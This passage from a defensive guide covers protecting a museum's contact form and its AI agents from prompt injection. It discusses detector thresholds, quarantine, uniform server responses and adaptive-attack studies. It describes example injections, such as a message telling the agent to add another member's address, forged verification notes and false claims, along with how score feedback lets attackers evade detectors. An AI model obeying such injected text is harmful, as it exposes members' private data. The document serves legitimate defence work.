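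None of the three collections comes from a contact form. The museum's messages are prose, like BIPIA's emails, but they reach the agent inside a record, like AgentDojo's data. The museum can therefore use this table only to shortlist detectors, then test them on its own messages. Liu's catch rates are also probably too high, because the attacks were fixed in advance and a real attacker can adapt.

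### Spam filters and web application firewalls

Many sites already send their forms through a spam filter. Akismet, the best known for WordPress, covers comments, contact forms and product reviews, and is advertised as 99.99% accurate at detecting spam. It doesn't appear to offer a check for prompt injection. According to the *Akismet Anti-spam* changelog, version 5.7 made comment checking available to agents through MCP in April 2026, but this only lets an agent check whether a comment is spam. A prompt injection written as a single polite message to one museum may not resemble spam.

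Some web application firewalls (WAFs), which inspect requests before they reach the site, now check for prompt injection. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes a score from 1 to 99, where a low score means a likely attack. A developer who blocks high scores by mistake would block harmless messages.

Cloudflare says it scans only endpoints that carry a particular label. *AI Security for Apps* (2026) says the product finds and labels AI endpoints automatically, using signs such as the request path and the way the response streams back. A contact form may show none of these signs, because it returns a short confirmation and the agent runs hours later. The museum would then have to add and label the form's endpoint by hand. Cloudflare also lists the scoring as a paid extra on its Enterprise plan, which many small sites can't afford.

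If Cloudflare doesn't recognise a request's format, it checks the entire body, according to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps*. That is a safe default, but the detector then scores the message together with the field names, email address and punctuation. If the detector is wrong and a firewall rule blocks the request, the message is lost, so for a contact form the museum should begin by logging the scores.

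### Screening on arrival and screening at reading

If the museum screens messages on arrival, it can stop hostile text before the CMS copies it to the enquiries mailbox, a backup or a system added later. It also needs to check each message only once, however often agents read it.

Screening records when an agent reads them covers text that skipped the form's checks, such as old submissions and entries that a plug-in inserted directly. Prompt Shields can scan an agent's tool responses, and Google Cloud's Model Armor can do the same for Google Cloud's own MCP servers. The museum has its own MCP server, so the CMS developer would have to call Model Armor from there.

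A check at reading time can also use a newer detector. Google released version 3 of Model Armor's filters in May 2026 and version 4 in September, and it will retire versions 1 and 2 in most regions on 17 December. If the museum screened a message in April, it used one of the versions due to be retired.

When the agent reads messages, several can also enter its context together, and two messages that are harmless separately can form an attack when combined. Model Armor checks each text independently and keeps no history, so it can detect such an attack only if the museum sends the combined messages as one text.

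AgentDojo's records label each value with a field name. When Liu removed these names, PIGuard's false positive rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its catch rate hardly changed. The museum should therefore send the detector the contents of the free-text fields without the surrounding JSON.

The museum can screen each submission on arrival and store the verdict with the detector's version number. The tool that fetches submissions can then withhold any record without a current verdict, and the museum can rescreen stored messages when it changes detectors. For the 360,000 old submissions, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model would need about nine hours at 92 milliseconds each. A 1% false positive rate would produce 3,600 false flags, which would take 120 hours to review at two minutes each, so the museum may prefer to block the agent's access to the oldest messages.

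The developer also has to decide what happens when the detector is unavailable. *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, the documentation for the AISIX gateway, describes a default that blocks the request if the check fails or times out. The contact form can do better by accepting the message, holding it unscreened and retrying the check. Drupal says its Akismet module similarly rechecks submissions after a service error.

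### Texts longer than the detector's limit

Prompt Guard 2 checks up to 512 tokens at a time, and Prompt Shields checks up to 10,000 characters. Model Armor's limit was 2,000 tokens in May 2025, and Google raised it to 65,536 in August 2026. At Google's estimate of four characters per token, the museum's longest message is about 500 tokens, just under Prompt Guard 2's limit. Some languages need more tokens for the same number of characters, so a long message in one of them might not fit.

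Detectors handle texts over their length limit in different ways. Most of those in Liu's study ignored everything after the limit. TrueFoundry, which makes another gateway, warns that an overlong request to Prompt Shields fails. In July 2025, Google said that Model Armor would report `SKIP_DETECTION` if it found nothing malicious in a text that exceeded a filter's limit. The museum's code must treat that result as "unscreened", because a check that looks only for a reported attack would let the text through.

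The alternative is to split the text and check each piece. If a split falls in the middle of an instruction, the detector may score both halves as harmless, even though the agent will read the whole instruction. Overlapping pieces reduce this risk. With pieces of 512 tokens that start every 384 tokens, neighbours share 128 tokens, so any instruction of up to 128 tokens appears complete in at least one piece. The site then uses the highest score of any piece as the score for the whole text. Overlap doesn't help if the parts of an instruction are far apart in the text.

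Splitting also increases false alarms, because each piece is another chance for one. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of pieces and the errors are independent, a harmless text in m pieces triggers a flag with probability

1 − 0.99^m

Salesforce's lead form accepted 42,000 characters. Splitting that into pieces without overlap would produce about 21 pieces and a 19% chance of a false alarm. Measured false-alarm rates can be higher. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a long-text test, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 95% of harmless inputs in an email-summary task, compared with under 1% of the harmless tool outputs in Liu's study. The tasks differ in more than length, but the gap is another reason to keep the message field short.

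### Why most flags are false

Suppose 5 of the museum's 10,000 monthly submissions are malicious, and the detector catches 90% of attacks with a 1% false positive rate. On average, it flags 4.5 of the malicious submissions and about 100 of the 9,995 harmless ones. Only about 4% of the roughly 104 flagged submissions are attacks.

The detector is wrong about few harmless messages, but there are 1,999 harmless messages for every malicious one. In general, if a share p of submissions is malicious, the catch rate is c and the false positive rate is f, the share of flags that are correct is

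pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

The next table gives the monthly results, with two minutes of an employee's time for each flag.

| Catch rate | False positive rate | Real attacks flagged | False alarms | Correct flags | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% | 17 hours |
| 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 100 | 4% | 3.5 hours |
| 90% | 0.1% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% | 29 minutes |
| 60% | 0.1% | 3 | 10 | 23% | 26 minutes |

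The museum would need a better detector to achieve the figures in the third row. If it only raises the threshold of its current detector, it will also miss more attacks, as in the last row.

A detector can still be worth using when only 4% of the messages it flags are malicious. The employee spends 3.5 hours reading flagged messages instead of 330 hours reading everything, and the agent receives one malicious message every two months instead of five a month. Those figures depend on the assumed 90% detection rate, which the museum can't verify against attacks it hasn't seen. A reviewer who sees 22 false alarms for each real attack may also start releasing messages without reading them properly.

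### Setting the threshold from the time available

The museum can calculate the highest false positive rate it can handle from the time its staff have to review flags. At two minutes per flag, staff can review 120 flags in four hours a month. If 5 of those are the real attacks, up to 115 can be false alarms, which is about 1.15% of the 9,995 harmless messages.

To find the matching threshold, the developer runs the detector on a typical month's 10,000 messages and sets the threshold at the 120th-highest score. An employee should read the 120 highest-scoring messages, in case some are attacks. The developer then tests the threshold by counting the flags in a different month, because it was chosen to produce 120 flags in the first.

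This method can fail if too many messages share the top scores. In one of Shire and Kim's tests, a classifier gave 32% of honest but security-related texts a score of at least 0.9 and gave very few a score in the middle. If 300 of the museum's messages score 0.99, no threshold will select the worst 120, so the museum will need another detector or more review time.

A small sample can't confirm a very low false positive rate. If a detector flags none of 1,000 harmless messages, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 30 false alarms a month. The museum must also repeat the test whenever the model changes, because the best threshold can change too. When Shire and Kim trained the same type of classifier five times, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

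Hosted services offer less choice. Model Armor has three levels, so the museum can count how many messages each would flag and pick the most sensitive one that doesn't flag more than staff can handle. Google recommends starting in a mode that logs detections without blocking anything. Prompt Shields has a similar "annotate" setting.

### Honest messages that look like attacks

A member receives an email in the museum's name, suspects fraud and pastes it into the contact form. The email tells the reader to disregard the museum's last letter and confirm a card number on another site. The member means no harm, but an agent might follow the stranger's instructions. The detector can reasonably flag this message, and the museum needs a person to read it quickly because somebody may be defrauding its members.

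A detector may also flag honest messages that give less reason for suspicion, such as a visitor's question about how the museum uses AI or a teacher's numbered steps for collecting a school group. Shire and Kim tested 872 honest texts on security and related subjects from public collections. Their best classifier flagged 31% of them, despite scoring over 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. No threshold reduced the 31% to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95.

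Shire and Kim chose these texts because they were difficult, so the museum shouldn't expect to lose a third of its mail. If 60 messages a month are like these texts, a similar detector would flag about 20. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 5.7% for a layered defence, mostly on text that resembled instructions. At that rate, the museum would have 570 false alarms a month, which would take 19 hours to review.

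Meta recommends training Prompt Guard 2 further on a site's own texts to reduce such errors. In September 2026, Google added a preview feature that uses word lists and patterns to exempt texts from detection. These exemptions are dangerous on a public form because a stranger can include the exempt words. Microsoft suggests exempting trusted sources, which could work for notes by the museum's staff but not for messages from visitors.

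### Quarantine, review and deletion

Quarantine means storing a submission where no agent can read it until a person has reviewed it. As with messages awaiting email verification, the museum should use a separate table that no agent's login can open, because a status mark in the ordinary submissions table isn't enough. The notification email should say only that a message is waiting, because the membership assistant can read the mailbox.

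Grey Ridge Signals keeps every flagged enquiry, but its system discards the language model's draft reply and sends the owner the original message under a warning banner. This approach suits a small firm whose mailbox isn't connected to an agent.

The museum's reviewer should see the message as plain text, without working links or images, along with the reason for the flag if the detector gives one. The reviewer shouldn't ask an AI assistant to summarise the queue, since the assistant would read the messages that the museum is keeping from it.

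A reviewer has three reasonable choices:

- **Answer the message personally.** This is often the quickest, because the reviewer has already read it, and the agent never needs to see it.
- **Release it to the agent.** The CMS records who released it and when, and the agent can then read it like any other submission.
- **Mark it as hostile.** The museum keeps it in quarantine as evidence for a fixed period and then deletes it.

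If the reviewer is unsure, answering personally is safest. The museum should also set a deadline, such as one working day, so that someone reporting a fraud doesn't wait behind a month's backlog of false alarms.

Drupal's Akismet module is a useful model for the queue, with bulk review, a "not spam" button and a scheduled purge. It can also discard blatant spam immediately. An injection detector shouldn't do the same with contact form messages, because 96% of those it deleted in the museum's example would be legitimate. Quarantined messages also contain names and email addresses, which is another reason to delete them on schedule.

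### The same response for every accepted message

The server should give the sender the same response whether or not the detector flagged the message:

```
HTTP/1.1 202 Accepted
Content-Type: application/json

{"status": "received", "reference": "M-90417"}
```

If flagged messages produced an error, an attacker could revise the text until the error disappeared. NeuralTrust, which sells a detector that works with Cloudflare, documents a setup in which the caller receives a 403 error with the words "Blocked by TrustGuard". This may help a developer who is testing a chatbot, but on a public form a stranger would learn that a filter blocked the submission and which product it was.

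Returning the detector's score would help an attacker more than returning only a yes or no, because a drop from 0.93 to 0.81 shows that the last change brought a rejected submission closer to passing. The server must therefore never return scores, including in headers, debug messages or a raw detector response that the code forwards by mistake. Rate limits slow this kind of search, but each returned score would still show the attacker whether a change helped.

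Response times and acknowledgement emails can also reveal the verdict. If screening takes longer for suspicious texts, the sender can measure the delay, so the server should store the message in a holding area and reply before the detector runs. It should also send every sender the same automatic acknowledgement email. Grey Ridge Signals sends none for flagged messages, to avoid confirming to an attacker that the submission arrived. But an attacker who first tests the form with an ordinary message can learn the verdict from the missing email.

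The server can still return specific validation errors, such as one for an invalid email address, because the format rules aren't secret and an honest visitor needs to correct the mistake.

The response has to be true as well as uniform. "Received" is accurate if an employee will read the flagged message. If the museum silently deleted flagged messages, an honest member whose message was flagged would wait for a reply and never get one.

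A uniform response protects a detector less if attackers can get their own copy. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download Prompt Guard 2 and see how it scores a message without sending the museum anything. Further training on the museum's own messages would make the downloaded copy match the museum's detector less closely, and keeping the detector's name private would leave attackers to guess which one to download.

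## How well filters hold against attackers who adapt

An attacker with a copy of the detector can revise a message until it passes. The catch rates in the previous section don't show how often this works, because nobody revised those attacks.

### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

A fixed test set consists of attacks that researchers assemble before testing. Each attack gets one try, and the result is the share that succeeded. An adaptive attacker revises the text after seeing the defence's response, and stops when a version works. How well a detector holds against such an attacker depends mainly on whether any text can pass it and still make the agent act, and on how long it takes to find one.

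Tests with fixed attacks and tests with adaptive attacks can give very different results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The developers of Meta SecAlign, a language model trained to ignore injected instructions, had reported that a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while the adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

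For the tests on AI agents, a language model proposed new versions of a hostile text, a program tried them on the defended agent, and the most promising versions went back to the model with their scores. The search stopped after 800 attempts. Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

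### Four detectors tested with feedback

Four of the twelve defences were detectors. The attacker could see each detector's score, whether it had flagged the text, and what the agent did next. The test used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attack from AgentDojo, and an attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task. These are the results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

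| Detector | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Median attempts before the first success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

The median excludes cases where the search never succeeded. PIGuard did best, but it cut the number of harmless tasks the agent completed by about half.

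Nasr and colleagues don't give a false positive rate, and the fall in completed tasks is only a rough substitute. An agent may read several tool results during one task, and one false flag can spoil the task. If each task involved five results, a false positive rate of 12% per result would be enough to cut completed tasks from 74% to 39%. Even 12% is far above the 1.15% that the museum's staff could handle, so the museum would have to make PIGuard less sensitive, which would let more attacks through. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the small gains from such detectors would remain after this adjustment.

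The attacks' success rate also depended on the agent's model. With GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 75% of the time without a detector and between 49% and 81% of the time with one. Both models date from 2025, and Google has since released two new versions of Model Armor's filters. The percentages may therefore not describe current products, but the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is a more lasting result.

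People did even better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but weren't told which defences were in use. Together they beat every challenge, though most individual attempts failed. In the challenge with Prompt Guard 2, between 1% and 24% of submissions succeeded, depending on the agent's model.

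Many of the texts that got through, like the museum's third submission, were not obviously hostile. A detector that judges each text on its own could not flag them without also flagging many more harmless texts.

### What changes when the form returns no score

The museum's form gives every sender the same reply. An attacker who posts to it doesn't see a score, a flag or the agent's actions, so the search that Nasr and colleagues ran would not work on the live form. They explain that even with a success-or-failure result, their search would be little more than random guessing, because the program could no longer identify which failures had come close. The museum therefore can't use the medians of 21 to 46 attempts to estimate how many hostile messages it can receive before one works.

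If the agent sends data to the attacker, the attacker still learns that the text works. After a failure, the attacker can't tell whether the detector caught the message, the agent ignored it or an employee deleted the draft.

This protection applies only to the live site. An attacker who rehearses on a copy with the same detector can see the scores again.

Another test suggests how much it helps to keep a defence secret. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different, harmless task and raises an alarm if the agent requests the same tool calls, since the outside text must then have caused them. With the agent on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, compared with 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it. However, the attacker in both tests could see the agent's output, which a sender at the museum can't.

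Withholding the score makes direct search much harder, but attackers may still do better than the fixed attacks in the table.

### Filters that remove the suspicious text

DataFilter, the rewriting filter mentioned earlier, is a language model that reads the agent's task and the outside text, then copies out the text without any instructions that don't belong to the task. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on an agent running on GPT-4o. Without a defence, fixed attacks from AgentDojo succeeded up to 42.5% of the time. DataFilter reduced the highest rate to 1.2%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%.

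The developers then wrote attacks aimed at the filter itself. These succeeded in none of the AgentDojo cases and in at most 1% of cases in SEP, a test of whether a model follows instructions hidden in its data. But when the developers used a model-driven search like the one in Nasr's study, the attacks succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 100% against an undefended agent. They say in the paper's abstract that DataFilter reduces attack success to "near zero" and don't mention the 83% there, although they acknowledge in the limitations section that a strong adaptive attack breaks the defence.

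Wang and colleagues describe an attacker with full knowledge of the system as an unrealistic but useful worst case. Their two results also show that a filter's success depends heavily on who attacks it. The developers almost never broke their own work despite trying in good faith, while an automated search usually did.

DataFilter also needs the agent's task as input. An early version without this input stopped every AgentDojo attack by deleting all sentences that looked like commands, including many harmless ones. At the museum, the task is to answer a visitor's message, and a request for a member's address may seem to be part of that task, no matter who sent it.

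*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) presents SONAR, a filter that uses a small model to estimate whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or is unrelated to it. The model outputs only probabilities, not text, so a hostile message can't make it write or do anything else.

SONAR compares each sentence S with the agent's task I and calculates two numbers:

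a = P(I supports S) − P(I contradicts S)

c = P(S contradicts I)

A low a or a high c makes a sentence suspicious. SONAR converts each number to a z-score, which is its distance from the message's average in standard deviations, and combines them:

q = z(c) + z(−a)

SONAR removes any sentence whose q is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the message's average, any sentence that reads like a command, and neighbouring sentences that seem to belong with them. Because it compares sentences within one message, it can adjust to different subjects and writing styles.

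This comparison works badly for short messages. Among three numbers, none can be more than √2, or about 1.41, standard deviations above the average, so no sentence in a three-sentence message can reach the threshold of 1.5. When no sentence reaches it, SONAR removes the most suspicious one anyway. The visitor who asked about the family rate wrote two sentences, so SONAR would always delete one of them. If it deleted the question, the agent would receive only the sentence saying that a card expires in March.

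SONAR also keeps at least one sentence of every text, because its design assumes that an attacker hid instructions in an otherwise harmless document. On a contact form, a stranger writes the whole message, so there may be no harmless part to keep.

SONAR reduced performance by about four percentage points in tests on clean texts, even though the texts averaged only 2.2 sentences. But in those tests the request came from the trusted user, and the text was only material to work on. In a contact form, the text contains the request, so losing a sentence matters more.

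Datta and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks, and the most successful worked in 5 of 208 cases (2.4%). Their optimised attack tried to lower only the contradiction score c and did not target SONAR's other checks. DataFilter looked equally strong against attacks its own developers designed, so the 2.4% is weak evidence about how SONAR would do against an open-ended search for attacks.

### Training the model to ignore instructions

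Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, leave the text unchanged and train the agent's model not to follow instructions in it. During training, the model receives a task and a text with an injected instruction, and writes an answer. A frozen copy of the original model receives the same task and text without the injection, and rates each token of the answer. The training signal for a token is

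A = ln P(token, according to the original model without the injection) − ln P(token, according to the trained model with the injection)

Suppose the injection is an instruction to add a sentence at the end, and the trained model follows it. The trained model might have given the first word of that sentence a probability of 0.5. Nothing prompts the original model to produce that word, so it might give it 0.001. A is then ln(0.001/0.5), or about −6.2, and the training makes the word less likely next time. Words that answer the real question have similar probabilities in both models, so training changes those probabilities little. Earlier training methods gave one grade to the whole answer, which doesn't work well when half of it is right.

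Peng and colleagues trained a separate attacking model against each version of the model and gave it ten tries on each of 1,024 examples. The attacks succeeded at least once in 97.9% of examples against the undefended model, 94.0% against the version trained with Meta SecAlign's method, and 9.0% against SecOPD. The average score on seven tests of ordinary performance stayed at 88.1%.

This is a large improvement against a strong attacker. If the ten tries were independent and equally likely to work, a 9% overall success rate would mean about 0.9% per try. At that rate, an attacker would need about 240 tries for a 90% chance of success, and the museum's limit on posts would start to matter. Real tries aren't independent, so this estimate is rough.

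The 9.0% also measures something different from what the museum needs to know, because SEP counts an attack as successful if the model's written answer carries out the injected instruction. In the test with tools, Peng and colleagues used only a fixed attack, which succeeded 4.7% of the time against SecOPD and 5.5% against the version trained with Meta SecAlign's method. That second version failed nearly every time in the adaptive SEP test, so the 4.7% is weak evidence of how SecOPD would hold up if an adaptive attacker targeted an agent with tools. Peng and colleagues don't claim to have solved prompt injection, and they also recommend limits on the agent's tools.

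To use SecOPD, the museum would have to run the published model itself or train another open one. Most small sites pay for access to a model and have to rely on its maker's training. Makers often report how well a model resists prompt injection in its system card, the document that describes its tests and risks. Before the museum compares two such figures, it should check:

- whether the attacker could revise the text after a failure;
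- whether the figure is for one attempt or for many;
- whether the maker's own filters were on, and whether customers get the same filters;
- whether the agent was using tools, browsing the web or only answering questions.

A 1% attack success rate after 100 attempts on each task is much stronger evidence that a filter works than a 1% rate after single attempts. Neither rate accounts for the museum's own instructions, tools and permissions.

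### Signals from inside the model

Other researchers look for signs of an attack in the agent's own model while it processes the text. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five such methods on two open models, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts for each model. They separated the attacks that the model followed from those it did not.

They measured each method by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the results for the two methods that differed most clearly.

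| Method and model | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| PIShield, Qwen | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield, Gemma | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker, Qwen | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention Tracker, Gemma | 0.887 | 0.636 |

PIShield learns to detect whether a text contains an injection. It was better at detecting attacks that failed, perhaps because an obvious injection is easy for both the detector and the agent's model to spot. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves from the trusted task to the outside text, was better at detecting attacks that worked.

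Because of this difference, a detector's catch rate can exaggerate its benefit. Suppose 20 out of 100 hostile messages would succeed without a detector. A detector that catches 10 of those 20 and 76 of the other 80 has a catch rate of 86%, but it prevents only half of the attacks that would have succeeded. When the museum tests a detector, it should therefore run the missed messages through a copy of the agent and count how many succeed.

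Gupta and Tembey set no threshold, so their results don't show how many attacks either method would catch at a 1% false positive rate. The attacker never saw the detectors' scores. Attention Tracker might do much worse against an attacker who could search for text that keeps its score low. Attention Tracker also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which customers of a hosted model normally don't have.

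### What the attackers could see

None of the studies in this table gives a false positive rate at a set threshold, so the last column shows the nearest available measure.

| Defence | What the attacker could see or use | Sample | Attack success | Effect on harmless use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four detectors (Nasr and colleagues) | The detector's score and flag, and the agent's output | 80 AgentDojo cases | 71–94% | Completed tasks fell from 74% to 39–72% |
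| DataFilter, developers' attacks | The filter's design | AgentDojo and 1,000 SEP examples | 0–1% | Completed tasks fell from 81.4% to 79.4% |
| DataFilter, model-driven attack | Full knowledge of the system and its defences | AgentDojo cases | 83% | No loss of completed tasks |
| SONAR | The filter's design and its contradiction score | 208 examples per attack | Up to 2.4% | About four points lower on clean texts |
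| SecOPD | The model's answers, used to train the attacker | 1,024 SEP examples, ten tries each | 9.0% | Average performance unchanged |
| Five internal signals (Gupta and Tembey) | The model's behaviour, but no detector scores | 2,000 attacks per model | Not tested as a block | No threshold set |

The percentages can't be ranked against each other because the tasks, models and attackers differ. DataFilter has two rows because it produced both the best result in the table and one of the worst.

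### Screening the text that the agent reads

In these tests, the defence and the agent receive the same text, but on a real site the two texts can differ. The museum might screen only the message, while the agent's tool also returns the sender's name. After the check, a plug-in might turn the message back into HTML, or an employee might edit the record. In each case, the agent reads text that the detector hasn't checked.

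Even a careful filter can create a difference of this kind. To preserve the format of a JSON record, DataFilter checks each value separately and then rebuilds the record. But the agent reads the values together, and their combined meaning may differ from what the filter found in each one.

The simplest remedy is to have one function assemble all the free text that the agent will receive from a record. The museum screens the output of that function and stores its SHA-256 hash, a short value that changes if any character of the text changes. When the agent requests the record, the server assembles the text again and compares the hashes:

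```python
text = text_for_agent(record)
digest = hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()

if digest != record["screened_digest"]:
    return hold_for_screening(record)

return text
```

If the name, the message or the function changes after screening, the hashes no longer match and the server holds the record for a new check. If the filter rewrites text, the museum should store the rewritten version and give that to the agent. The original must stay where the agent can't read it, or the agent may still find the deleted instruction.

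### Attacks that contain no instruction

A filter that looks for instructions can't detect an attack that contains none. In agent data injection, an attacker makes outside text look like a trusted field or record. For example, a contact-form message could include a line that looks like the museum's own note that staff have checked the sender's identity. The line doesn't tell the agent to do anything, but the agent may treat it as part of the record and then answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

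This problem can occur even when the CMS stores the message correctly. In the database, the false note is part of the message field, and a program that reads the JSON would never treat it as a real field. The agent's model has no such separation and must infer from the layout where the visitor's words end. Agentjacking exploited a similar confusion, because the attacker's text looked like part of Sentry's own template.

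An attacker may not need to imitate a record. Suppose a stranger writes, "Your colleague agreed on the telephone that I could have the family rate." An honest member might write the same sentence. No detector can distinguish the false claim from the true one by its wording, because the difference depends on what the colleague said, which is not in the message.

The defences described above can all miss a false statement that is relevant to the agent's task. DataFilter removes instructions that don't belong to the task, but a false statement about the family rate is relevant to a renewal. SONAR looks for sentences that conflict with the task, and this one fits it well. SecOPD trains the model to ignore instructions in outside text but still use the facts in it, and this training doesn't distinguish true facts from false ones.

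The same sentence can also fool an employee, but the employee may remember that the museum never gives discounts by telephone, or may ask the colleague. The agent has only its instructions and the records it can look up. If these don't settle the matter, the agent has no sound basis for treating the claim as true, even if the detector flags nothing.

### The dispute over the worth of filters

People who build and test agents disagree about how useful filters are. OpenAI calls its guardrails a first wave of protection. Despite their results, Nasr and colleagues take a similar view, describing detectors as a "useful-but limited" part of a defence because detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Willison is much more critical of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

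The case against filters is that an attacker can find a text they miss and reuse it. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so a text that passes once will keep passing until the museum changes the detector or the threshold. If a detector misses 1% of possible attacks, an attacker can look for a text in that 1% and send only that. That text may then succeed nearly 100% of the time. By contrast, a backup system that fails on one night in a hundred may be acceptable, because its failures are random and unlikely to fall on the night when the museum needs the backup.

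Adding detectors doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but detectors that learned from similar examples tend to miss similar texts. An adaptive attacker can also search for a text that passes both. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined. Each extra detector also adds false alarms.

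Filters can still help because not every attacker will do this work. Someone who sends one copied text to thousands of sites doesn't know which detector the museum uses and won't revise the text for a single contact form. The results for fixed attacks are a reasonable guide to how a filter will perform against that sender, provided the detector suits the museum's messages. A filter also makes an attack more work, because someone who could once have succeeded with a first draft now has to test and revise it.

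SecOPD somewhat strengthens the case for filters and trained models. Peng and colleagues say their result challenges the view that nobody can rely on a model to be secure. A fall in the attack success rate from 97.9% to 9.0% is a real reduction in risk, especially if the form also limits how often a sender can try. But an attack that succeeds 9% of the time is still a serious threat to an agent that can release the entire member list at once.

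Much of the disagreement therefore comes from different assumptions about who attacks and how much damage they can do. The first view fits a site that mostly receives copied attacks and whose agent can make only small mistakes that staff can correct. The second fits a site that holds something worth a tailored attack, or whose agent can do serious damage before anyone notices.

The museum has both situations. Its enquiry agent saves drafts, and an employee reads each one before sending it. If a hostile message passes the filter, the employee still has a chance to notice another member's address in the reply. A detector with an acceptable number of false alarms is worth its small cost there, as long as the employee actually reads the drafts and the screen doesn't load outside images. The membership manager's assistant can open every member's record and send email from her mailbox. One message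 that passes the filter could be enough to expose the members' data, so even a 99% catch rate would not justify letting an assistant with those permissions read strangers' messages.

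## Passing stored text to the agent and limiting what it can do

Some hostile messages will pass any filter, so the museum has to decide how much of each message an agent receives and what the agent can do after reading it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) give a principle for both decisions in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, but think an agent built for one job can.

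The safest choice is to withhold the free text from the agent. The next safest is to have a separate model turn the text into fixed fields. Passing on the text itself, labeled with its source, protects the agent least.

### Withholding the free text

The agent needs only the date, the topic and the membership number to sort and count the submissions and to prepare the museum's standard renewal instructions for anyone who chose "renewal". The message can't affect an agent that never receives it, so this protection doesn't depend on a detector or on the model's training.

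However, the visitor who asked about the family rate would get only the standard instructions, and an employee would have to read every message under "other". The museum could add a second list to the form that asks which rate the visitor wants. A few such lists would cover many routine questions, but if the form had twenty, people would call the museum instead.

The museum can block the membership assistant's access to messages, comments and reviews altogether, since its work on renewals doesn't depend on them.

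### An extraction model for the contact form

An extraction model with no tools of its own reads the free text and fills in fixed fields. The idea goes back to *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which splits an assistant into a privileged model that can use tools and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text. In its guidance on agents, OpenAI similarly recommends that developers extract only specific fields from outside text, such as values from a fixed list.

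For messages about membership, the museum could use this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "required": ["request", "rate", "needs_person"],
  "properties": {
    "request": {
      "enum": ["how-to-renew", "price", "cancel",
               "lost-card", "change-details", "other"]
    },
    "rate": {
      "enum": ["single", "family", "student", "not-stated"]
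    },
    "needs_person": {"type": "boolean"}
  }
}
```

The extraction model sets `needs_person` to true if the message contains anything the other two fields don't cover. The museum's third submission asked how to renew a card, then told the agent to put another member's address in the reply. The result might be:

```json
{"request": "how-to-renew",
 "rate": "not-stated",
 "needs_person": true}
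```

There is no field for the hostile sentence, so the agent never receives it, and an employee reads the message. If the sentence caused the extraction model to set `needs_person` to false, the sender would receive the standard renewal instructions.

Now suppose a developer adds a `summary` field so that the agent can write friendlier replies:

```json
{"request": "how-to-renew",
 "rate": "not-stated",
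 "needs_person": false,
 "summary": "Asks how to renew. [The sentence about another member's address.]"}
```

The extraction model may have worked correctly, because an accurate summary of the message mentions both requests. But the agent now receives the hostile sentence, which looks like output from the museum's own system. A shorter character limit wouldn't help much, since 200 characters leave room for about 33 words.

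The original schema allows 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 results. A developer can list all 48 and decide what the agent should do with each, but nobody can do that for every possible summary. Dates and numbers within a fixed range also leave no room for hidden sentences, but fields for names, reasons and "other details" do.

A hostile message can still make the extraction model output the wrong value, such as "cancel" for someone who never asked to cancel. So the museum should allow only values that would be safe for a stranger to choose from a list on the form. "Cancel" can open a cancellation request for an employee to check, but it must not end a membership.

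The extraction step also needs these precautions:

- The server's code checks the result against the schema. If the result fails, the code holds the message and gives the agent a fixed error code. An error report that quoted the invalid value would pass the stranger's words to the agent.
- The extraction model receives one message at a time, with no member records. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest putting many texts into one request to save money. On a public form, that would let one sender's message change the fields extracted from another's.

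The main drawback is that staff still have to handle unusual messages. If 30% of the museum's submissions need a person, employees would spend about 100 hours a month on them at two minutes each, which is still less than a third of the time needed to read everything.

### Provenance labels

Some work depends on the visitor's exact words, such as drafting an answer to a complaint. If the museum gives the agent those words, the tool should return them in a field of their own with a provenance label, a stored mark that says who supplied the text and by what route it arrived:

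```json
{"id": 90417,
 "topic": "renewal",
 "visitor_text": {
   "source": "contact-form",
   "sender_verified": false,
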